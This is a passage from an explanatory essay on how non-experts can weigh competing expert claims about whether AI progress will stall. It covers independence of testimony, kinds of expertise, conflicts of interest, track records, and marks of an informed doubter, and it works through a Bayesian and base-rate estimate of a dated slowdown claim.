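| One expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Five experts who judged independently | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| One expert and four who repeat the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that this principle about copied opinions isn't always true. It does seem to fail in at least one case, when someone carefully compares several sources before choosing one to follow. Her choice gives the novice a reason to think that source reliable, even if she then repeats it word for word.

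Many people in the debate about AI repeat what others say. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2017) points out that even experts' opinions are mostly second-hand, because many haven't read the key studies and rely on what colleagues say about them. Few of the researchers who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey can have trained a leading model, since only a handful of companies train them. On the other side, forecasters who moved their dates earlier in November were often reacting to the same METR report about the same company.

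Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies. Naam argues against an intelligence explosion and *AI 2027* predicts one, but both say AI is improving very fast. Naam's case would be easier to make if progress were slower, so he is unlikely to be repeating his opponents' view out of loyalty.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus. That is good advice for someone merely curious about whether AI will stall, but a student choosing a degree can't wait ten years for the experts to agree, so she has to act on a rough probability.

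### Who is an expert on the future of AI?

Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by scientists from other fields, people trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, and, at the top, leaders who have won major prizes. She gives much more weight to the top few levels.

Leading AI researchers disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio thinks progress is unlikely to stall and Hinton warns that machines may soon surpass us, while LeCun thinks language models won't lead to real intelligence. Richard Sutton, who won the award later, agrees with LeCun about language models but proposes a different remedy.

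Prizes also tend to come decades after the work, when the field may have moved on to another method. Marvin Minsky received the Turing Award in 1969, the year he and Papert wrongly dismissed networks with several layers. Fifteen years later, he was right about expert systems, which were built on the symbolic methods he had spent much of his career on. Two cases prove little, but people who have worked on a method for a long time plausibly know its weaknesses better than they know a rival's strengths. By that reasoning, Sutton deserves close attention on what reinforcement learning still lacks and somewhat less on how far pretraining can go.

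In the 2002 article *Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a better way to sort the participants. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a science, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it usefully with the people who add to it. They give scientists no special authority outside their own specialism.

The best example is Collins himself, a sociologist who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. Drawing on a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that tests on a 40-metre prototype hadn't taught the team enough about noise to build four-kilometre machines with confidence. Barish built them, and in 2015 an upgraded LIGO made the first detection. Collins could argue a technical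 question with a leading physicist, but that doesn't show that he was right.

This kind of expertise takes long immersion. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) suggests that it also fades or becomes distorted without continued contact with practitioners, and warns against a "lite" version that would let people join technical debates just by claiming the label. *On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004) had already criticized the category as too loose because it put activists, critics, journalists and sociologists on the same level.

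All this applies to the bloggers, philosophers and journalists who write much of what outsiders read about AI. Some of them talk to researchers every week and know the subject well. But the field changes so quickly that a critic who stopped talking to researchers in 2023 would have missed reasoning models. An outsider can check which models a writer discusses and whether researchers argue with him.

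People without scientific credentials can also have contributory expertise. When fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached the hills of Cumbria in England, government scientists ignored local farmers who knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there. Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016 about radiologists, who knew far less than he did about neural networks but knew what their job consisted of. Anyone who uses AI for demanding work every day knows something about its present failures that its developers may not, although this is little help in predicting how the next model will perform.

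Collins and Evans also observe that scientists at the centre of a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing counterarguments. Colleagues a step further out read simplified accounts and become certain sooner. For example, METR gave a wide range for how much Anthropic had sped up, but people who retell the finding usually say "twice as fast". When a commentator sounds surer than the researchers he cites, the extra certainty probably didn't come from evidence.

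### What each side stands to gain

Anderson's list of reasons to doubt someone's honesty starts with conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap could exist even if nobody lied, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at an AI company.

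AI companies have a strong interest in appearing to make fast progress, but they also hold evidence that nobody else has. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but outsiders didn't see the figures until November. That summer, a sceptic could have reasoned well from all the public evidence and still been wrong about pretraining, while many OpenAI employees would have known the sceptic was wrong.

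METR's report on Anthropic involves both private evidence and a financial stake. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. The report came out two weeks before the company's shares were due to start trading, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, and Anthropic might really want to protect trade secrets, but an outsider can't tell whether the removed evidence contains those or inconvenient facts. She can reasonably treat the published numbers as good evidence and give much less weight to conclusions that depend on the removed evidence.

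Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that a job in the industry makes someone a worse commentator on AI. The recent record mostly contradicts this. In Todd's review, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters and the public, who had far less to gain. An outsider who knows the direction and rough size of a speaker's bias can correct for it instead of ignoring the speaker. Todd's figures suggest multiplying company leaders' timelines by up to three. That correction is based on near-term promises and might be far too small for promises about 2035.

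Critics have something to lose as well. LeCun and Sutton each run a company that is trying to build an alternative to language models. Gary Marcus has written books and a newsletter on the failings of the current approach, and he is now known for that position. A writer whose paying subscribers enjoy hearing that AI is a bubble could lose much of his income if he changed his mind. Being known for one opinion can bias a person as much as owning shares, though disclosure statements don't list it.

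The most useful statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by reporting how often its agents failed at complex programming, so those figures deserve more trust than a boast would. Sandman similarly advises people who want to convince sceptics to choose an expert who leans towards the sceptics' side.

### Track records

Goldman thought experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence. Novices who can't judge a prediction when it is made may still be able to check later whether it came true. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Outsiders can check many AI forecasts within a year or two, sooner than forecasts in most sciences.

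A single yes-or-no forecast may come true by luck. Goldman is more impressed by someone who repeatedly finds the right answer among a great many possible ones, as a doctor does when she picks the one drug that works from thousands. In 2021, Kokotajlo described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning. By Goldman's standard, that description is better evidence of insight than a correct bet on whether AI would pass some exam.

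Credentials can't replace a record of accurate predictions. Harford recalls that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic predictions from specialists, they were barely more accurate than random guesses. A record from another field is harder to interpret. The economics blogger who published Naam's essay introduced him as someone who had foreseen the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people. Naam evidently understands how technologies get cheaper, which is relevant to computing costs, but it is much less clear that this helps him judge whether AI can do research.

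### Williams's responsible sceptic

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a kind of doubter he considers worth hearing. He questions what he calls the superintelligence perspective. People who hold it expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, far surpass the most capable humans soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly.

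His responsible sceptic accepts that AI's abilities are improving fast, but doubts that change will be as fast or as large as enthusiasts expect. She thinks AI may improve itself more slowly than they predict, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and society may take longer to change. She doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they already do or are clearly about to do, or confidently announce that deep learning will hit a wall. Nor does she assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce.

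One of Williams's reasons is that predictions of the largest and fastest transformation in history need extraordinary evidence, because extraordinary things rarely happen. Other sceptics of this kind give more specific reasons. Naam thinks each advance takes more effort than the last. Narayanan, whom Williams counts among the responsible sceptics, expects people to remain busy with the work between tasks. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicted at least a year of rapid progress with the help of AI coding assistants. He accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

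Williams is broadly sympathetic to such arguments but considers none of them decisive. He also points out that they show, at most, that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale. If AI transforms the economy in 30 years instead of five, governments still have to prepare for it.

#### Is the standard fair?

Some doubters reject the direction too. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine could ever reach even human level. Williams's definition makes it hard for such people to count as responsible, however well they argue.

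The definition is flawed because it covers both how a person reasons and what she concludes. It can fairly require everyone to accept what current systems can do, since anyone can check that. But whether a system is "clearly on track" to do something else is often the point in dispute. Some confident predictions that AI would hit a wall have also been right. An equivalent standard in 1984 would have excluded Minsky and Schank, who foresaw the collapse of the expert-systems boom.

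In Williams's defence, he accepts that AI progress might hit a wall and objects to confidence that it will. A sceptic who gave a wall a 20% chance by 2030 and explained what would cause it would meet his standard. He rejects mysterious mechanisms when people merely assume them. Landgrebe and Smith at least offer an argument about complexity, which an outsider can judge on its merits.

LeCun and Sutton don't fully belong to either side. They reject language models as the route to intelligence, but both are trying to build intelligent machines another way, so they dispute the method more than the direction of AI progress. Newport's claim is about two companies, and someone could accept it and still expect a third to succeed with a different design.

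Williams's standard works better as a summary of what the evidence has suggested since 2022 than as a test of who may join the debate. Its fairest requirement is that sceptics accept what current systems can do. Enthusiasts should accept just as readily what those systems fail at.

### Five marks of an informed doubter

An outsider can look for five things in any article about the future of AI, whichever side the writer is on:

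- **Current examples.** The writer discusses recent models or figures and says which ones.
- **A stated mechanism.** He explains what would stop progress or speed it up.
- **Predictions made in advance.** Some of them should already have come due.
- **An answer to the best objection.** He addresses the strongest opponent, not the silliest.
- **Admitted errors.** He says where he was wrong and what he changed as a result.

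Many articles fail on the fourth. A writer at the blog The Deep Dish has come to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, but his fellow sceptics embarrass him. He says most of them either call the idea implausible or explain it away as a substitute religion. Neither response shows that the idea is false.

Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) is a good text by a doubter to test because it is written in a popular style and full of numbers. It opens with an advertisement for his $70-a-year newsletter. Zitron then argues that AI companies need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to pay for their data centres. The text from the enthusiasts' side is the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project.

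| Mark | The doubter's opening argument | The enthusiasts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current examples | Yes: recent figures for data centres, debt and chips | Yes: METR's assessment, then five days old |
| Stated mechanism | Yes: construction costs more than lenders and customers can supply | Yes: AI speeds up the research that improves AI |
| Predictions in advance | Partly: an amount and a date, but no probability | Yes: dates and probabilities for superhuman AI |
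| Answer to the best objection | No: it answers people who complain that he owns no shares | Partly: several checks on the date, most of them using Anthropic's data |
| Admitted errors | None | Yes: their August model had made the reported speed-up look very unlikely |

Zitron argues better than his tone suggests. He calls his opponents liars, cowards and imbeciles, which is not evidence about AI, but he also says what would have to happen for him to be wrong. For example, he says Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing it has ordered. Outsiders will be able to check that figure. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI passed $100 billion a year in July, a month after he wrote, so the target looks less remote than he implies, though revenue doesn't show whether either company is profitable.

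Anyone can check one of his calculations by multiplying. He takes 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $80–100 billion per gigawatt and gets a cost of $9.5–15 trillion, but the correct answer is $15.2–19 trillion. The mistake makes his case look weaker than his figures allow, so it suggests carelessness more than bias. A greater weakness is that companies often cancel planned data centres and don't have to pay for ones they never build.

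The forecast has more of the marks, but its authors also have a reputation built on expecting fast progress, and their main evidence comes from one company. The comparison also doesn't show that enthusiasts are generally better informed. Naam's doubts would show many more of the marks than Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had already arrived. Naam uses current data, explains his mechanism, replies to objections and warns that he may be underestimating AI as others have.

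#### What the marks can't show

These signs of an informed doubter are easier to fake than a track record. A writer can mention a model released last week, admit a trivial mistake and answer a carefully chosen objection. The signs also favour people who publish often, since someone who rarely writes has few predictions to check and few errors to admit. Readers also need some knowledge of the subject to recognise the best objection. A novice can read the writer's most capable opponent, or ask a current model for the strongest case against the article.

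An uninformed person may still be right. In 2022, someone who knew AI only from science fiction and was sure it would soon win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would have made a better forecast than the superforecasters. Someone who dismissed Hinton's advice about radiologists because they thought hospitals never change would have been right about the jobs, but for a poor reason.

By Goldman's formula, if someone would predict a wall whether or not one was coming, the ratio for his opinion is 1, and a novice should leave her odds unchanged. A foolish argument that AI will stall is not evidence that it won't, and the same goes for foolish arguments that nothing can stop it.

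Weak arguments for a fundamental obstacle are evidence against one only if capable people have had good reason to look for a stronger argument and haven't found it. Investors who bet against AI shares, for instance, would pay well for convincing proof that progress must soon end. They don't seem to have any, but this is only slight evidence against a fundamental obstacle in the near future, because the early signs of one can be too faint for anyone to detect.

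## Reaching a probability and revising it

Someone who has tested a doubt about AI and assessed the people who raised it still has to decide how likely it is to come true. The warning about scaling in the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a good claim to practise on, because capable people made it, journalists repeated it, and it gives no date for when it would come true. The study started in 2014 and is based at Stanford University. Every five years a panel answers 12 standing questions about AI and compares its answers with the previous panel's.

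### What the AI100 panel wrote

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 takeaways. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but warns that it is "running into data and compute constraints". The panel says this is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute.

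The warning got stronger as others repeated it. The news site The Next Web published the story by Constantin (2026) as *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. That headline suggests scaling will stop, whereas a constraint may only slow it. The German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), translates "constraints" as *Grenzen*, which means limits. Stanford's own article had a very different headline, "The World Has Changed", which is linked in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

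The panel's last takeaway is that few people predicted where AI would be today and that, if the current pace is sustained, the next five years should "surprise us just as much". The panel also wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." This seems to conflict with the first takeaway, which on its own might lead a reader to expect a slowdown. Both takeaways can be right if longer reasoning makes up for the gains that scaling no longer delivers.

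### Giving the claim a date

The takeaway names no measure and no deadline, so an outsider has to add them. One version is that progress on a named index will halve within two years. The record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the claim could be:

*Between 1 December 2027 and 1 December 2028, the highest score on the index will rise by less than 7.5 points.*

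Epoch AI sometimes revises old scores, so both scores should come from the list it publishes at the end. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so the claim could come true without any slowdown in research if companies kept their best models to themselves.

This claim goes well beyond what the panel wrote, because it covers every source of progress and not just scaling. A rough calculation shows how much difference that makes. The inputs here and in the rest of the calculation are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own. Say there is a 60% chance that shortages of data and computing power will seriously reduce the gains from scaling by 2028. If they do, there is a 20% chance that reasoning, tools and better algorithms won't make up enough of the loss to prevent a halving. If they don't, there is still a 5% chance of a halving for some other reason. The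 total is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

Someone can therefore think the panel is probably right about scaling and still give the dated claim only a 14% chance.

### Choosing a starting probability

That calculation relies on guesses about how AI works. Another way to start is from the base rate, meaning how often claims of the same kind have come true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials:

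(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally plausible. It works as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure, so a short run of failures never brings the estimate to zero. After eight failed predictions that AI would stall, it gives the next one a (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%, chance of being right.

The rule assumes that each trial says something new about the rate, which failed predictions about AI often don't. If eight people forecast rain for the same Saturday and it stays dry, all eight are wrong, but there has been only one dry Saturday. In the same way, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 refuted many predictions of a stall at once. The answer therefore depends on how one counts:

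| How the outsider counts the record | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate failures | 1/10 | 10% |
| Eight failures that amount to three separate ones | 1/5 | 20% |
| Eight failures that amount to one | 1/3 | 33% |
| Eight separate failures, plus the correct doubts about one-layer networks and expert systems | 3/12 | 25% |

Counting predictions also leaves out any slowdown that nobody predicted, which counting years avoids. If the pace of progress has not halved in any of the 14 years since a neural network won the ImageNet contest, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 15/16 that it won't halve next year and 16/17 that it won't halve the year after. Multiplying the two gives a 15/17 chance that it won't halve in either year, and so about a 12% chance that it will. Years aren't fully independent either, and nobody was keeping a comparable index in 2012.

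These methods give answers from 10% to 33%. A start at 15% is reasonable, and so is one at 20%.

### Adding the evidence

Odds are easier to update with evidence than probabilities are. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 15% gives odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by Goldman's ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

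Take the panel's warning first. A panel like this might issue such a warning 60% of the time if a halving were coming and 40% of the time if it weren't, since everyone already knew that text was limited and chips were expensive. That multiplies the odds by 1.5. On the other side are the recent signs of faster progress at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pretraining. If they are half as likely with a halving on the way as without one, they multiply the odds by 0.5:

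0.18 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.13/1.13, or about 12%. Changing one input at a time shows which ones deserve the most thought:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Start at 5% | 4% |
| Start at 33% | 27% |
| The panel's warning adds nothing (factor of 1) | 8% |
| The panel's warning is strong evidence (factor of 3) | 21% |
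| Recent progress is strong evidence (factor of 0.2) | 5% |
| Recent progress is weak evidence (factor of 0.8) | 17% |

The starting point matters most, but it depends on a judgement about how many of the old failures were separate. The factor for recent progress is also doubtful, because a curve that will soon flatten looks almost the same as one that won't. A factor of 0.8 may be fairer than 0.5.

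An outsider can easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying by 0.5 for METR's report on Anthropic and by 0.5 again for the forecasts it prompted would give 6%, half of what the evidence supports.

Readers can use the same arithmetic to check claims from people who are very sure. Raising the probability of a halving from 15% to 90% takes evidence about 50 times as likely if a halving is coming as if it isn't, and lowering it from 15% to 1% takes evidence about 17 times as likely if a halving isn't coming as if it is. Neither side has published evidence that strong about the next two years.

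### Obstacles that nobody has named

Optimists often go through the proposed obstacles one at a time, argue that each is unlikely, and conclude that nothing will go wrong. But the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen can be fairly high. Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions. If each had a 3% chance of halving progress within two years, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

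1 − 0.97^7 ≈ 19%

The seven frictions aren't independent. A financial crash, for example, would cut spending on both chips and power stations. The chance that at least one friction halves progress could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if they always occurred together, to 21%, if no two ever did. The 3% for each friction also has to be the chance that it halves progress after developers have tried every substitute, which is much lower than the chance that it causes trouble.

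The list can't include what nobody has thought of. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, discusses this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), an essay he published a week before he joined Anthropic. He believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth in language models' abilities, but had "no earthly idea" what. His only evidence was that people who scale something up across many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they didn't foresee.

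Carlini compares the usual arguments about AI's limits with a plan to reach the Moon by building taller towers, or by balloon. Physics explains why neither method would work, but no known law limits language models in the same way, and he had watched them pass one supposed limit after another, including some he had proposed himself. He also points out that some real physical limits turned out not to matter. Nobody could fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but engineers switched to transistors.

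Carlini's best example of a halt that was hard to see coming is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. It soon fell by half and never recovered, and nobody walked on the Moon in the five decades after 1972, though someone extrapolating from the 1960s might have expected a base there. The rockets still worked, but landings earned no money and voters had other priorities. AI companies do earn money, so the comparison fits them less well than when Carlini made it, but they too have relied on fast-growing budgets.

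Allowing 5% for unforeseen obstacles would raise the 19% to 23%, about twice the 12% from the odds. The gap is useful because it prompts the outsider to look for the reason. The 3% may be too high for most of the seven, or 14 good years may be weak evidence about a period in which spending can't keep multiplying.

### How wide should the range be?

AI forecasters tend to be too sure of their predictions. In late 2024 Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for each answer as a 90% confidence interval, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the true value. Carlini (2025) published the responses before the outcomes were known.

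Carlini could already tell that many forecasters were overconfident, because their ranges contradicted one another. One question asked what share of participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Careful forecasters' ranges should contain the result about 90% of the time, but no possible result fell inside more than half of these ranges. Anyone who was unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

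The respondents were readers of one researcher's website who chose to take part, so they may not be typical. They were presumably better informed than most people, but when they answered, some put the top of their range for the programming contest below the median human, a level that Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 had probably already reached.

Carlini advises having wide error bars. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if within three to five years models could do most or all economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. From about 2018 to 2021, he had wrongly treated language models as toys.

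A range can also be too wide to be useful. One respondent's range for the value of an AI company ran from $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is nearly certain to be right but doesn't help an investor. Ranges should also narrow as evidence comes in. In February 2025 Carlini gave at least a 10% chance that language models would not advance much in the next two years. With two months of that period left, the progress since then has ruled that out.

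A range is also a good check on a probability. Someone who gives the index claim a 12% chance can't be 90% sure that the record will rise by 10 to 20 points that year. That would leave only 10% for all the outcomes outside the range, including a halving.

### Asking an AI forecaster

An outsider can now get a second opinion from an AI forecaster. This is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two AI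 systems could share blind spots.

These systems have become very good at ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its forecasting test. Epoch AI explains that some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as share prices or armed conflicts. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters matched or beat the best human forecasters on such questions. He put general models about six months behind the specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that, in a tournament in late 2025, a good scaffold improved performance as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

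There are two objections to the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right that the humans and the AI systems never competed at the same time. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the questions for which forecasters were told the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, none clearly beat that price, and 442 did worse. So when a question has a busy market, an outsider can look up the price.

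For a claim about the future of AI, three weaknesses matter more:

- **Conditional questions.** An outsider may want to know how likely a halving is if the supply of chips from Taiwan stops. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that specialists expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.
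- **Causes.** Even a good answer to an "if" question may not reveal what causes what. If AI progress slowed after investors pulled out, they might have left because they saw the slowdown coming. Researchers are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.
- **AI progress itself.** In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. It did so in September. Alexander says they have underestimated AI every year, though some specialists he spoke to don't think this is a special problem.

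Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The AI systems have the same limitation, because their good scores come from questions that were settled quickly.

Better systems might overcome some of this. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander suggests that, unlike a sports match, a question that depends on whether AGI is within easy reach may involve almost no chance, so a clever enough forecaster could know nearly everything about it. But some of the facts that would settle it are AI company secrets, which outside forecasters can't look up.

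An AI forecaster is still worth $8. It can find loopholes in the wording, collect earlier cases and argue against the user's view. Asking it for the chance of a rise of less than 7.5 points, and separately for the chance of a rise of at least 7.5, is a useful check because the two answers should add up to 100%. If the system gave a halving a 20% chance, its record of underestimating AI would justify a somewhat lower figure. The size of that correction is a guess, and after a year of surprises the next generation of forecasters may overestimate AI instead.

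### What should change the estimate

It is best to decide in advance what would count as evidence, because almost any news can be made to fit an existing opinion. These observations would bear on the index claim:

| Observation during 2027 | Effect on the chance of a halving |
|---|---|
| Several tests with room left show slower growth for a year | Raises it a lot |
| New, larger models barely beat smaller ones, even after reinforcement learning | Raises it |
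| AI companies fail to raise money for their next data centres | Raises it, with a delay |
| First scores on newly published tests stay flat from one generation of models to the next | Raises it |
| OpenAI's models speed up as Anthropic's did | Lowers it |
| Models keep improving at the same pace while spending on computing levels off | Lowers it a lot |
| Models become clearly better at open-ended work | Lowers it |

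The second and third resemble signs that Carlini named in March 2025, soon after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5. He also said it would be a sign in favour of growth if developers used the outputs of one generation of models to train the next. Developers were already doing almost exactly this with reinforcement learning, which has since become standard.

Other news should hardly change the estimate, because it is about equally likely whether or not the pace of progress is about to halve. Examples include a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word, a benchmark levelling off at 97%, and an AI proving another famous theorem.

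An outsider can also work out today how much a future observation should matter. Call 2027 a slow year if the index rises by less than 7.5 points. If a halving in 2028 is coming, a slow 2027 might have a 40% chance, and if it isn't, 10%. Starting from 12%, a slow year would raise the estimate to about 35%, and any other year would lower it to about 8%. A slow year has a chance of about 14%, so the average of the two possible results is still 12%:

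0.14 × 35% + 0.86 × 8% ≈ 12%

This holds for any honest estimate. Someone who gives a halving a 12% probability but is sure that next year's news will raise that figure should raise it now.

### The cost of each mistake

Whether 12% is high or low depends on the decision it's used for. Suppose a small company's new product will work only if the models of 2028 are much better than today's. A simpler version that runs on existing models would cost $100,000 to prepare, and without it a slowdown would cost the company $1 million. The company should therefore prepare the simpler version if the chance of a slowdown is above 10% (100,000 divided by 1,000,000), as it is at 12% but not at 8%. Because 12% is so close to that threshold, it would be worth spending a few days on the starting probability.

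A city deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks faces the opposite risk. If preparation costs $1 million, and being unprepared for much stronger AI would cost $20 million, the city should skip it only if it is more than 95% sure that progress will slow enough to make preparation unnecessary. A mayor who agreed with the most pessimistic reading of the AI100 report, and put the chance of such a slowdown at 80%, should still prepare. Attackers would still have today's models even if progress stopped completely.

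So the same 12% can justify a fallback plan at the company and a defence plan in the city. Planning for a halt that doesn't come does the most harm when people put off work that takes years, such as retraining staff or writing laws, because AI will have advanced further by the time they start. If progress does halt, the people hurt most by having dismissed that possibility are those who borrowed against future progress. A company that finances a data centre with ten-year debt still has to make the payments if the models stop improving in the second year.
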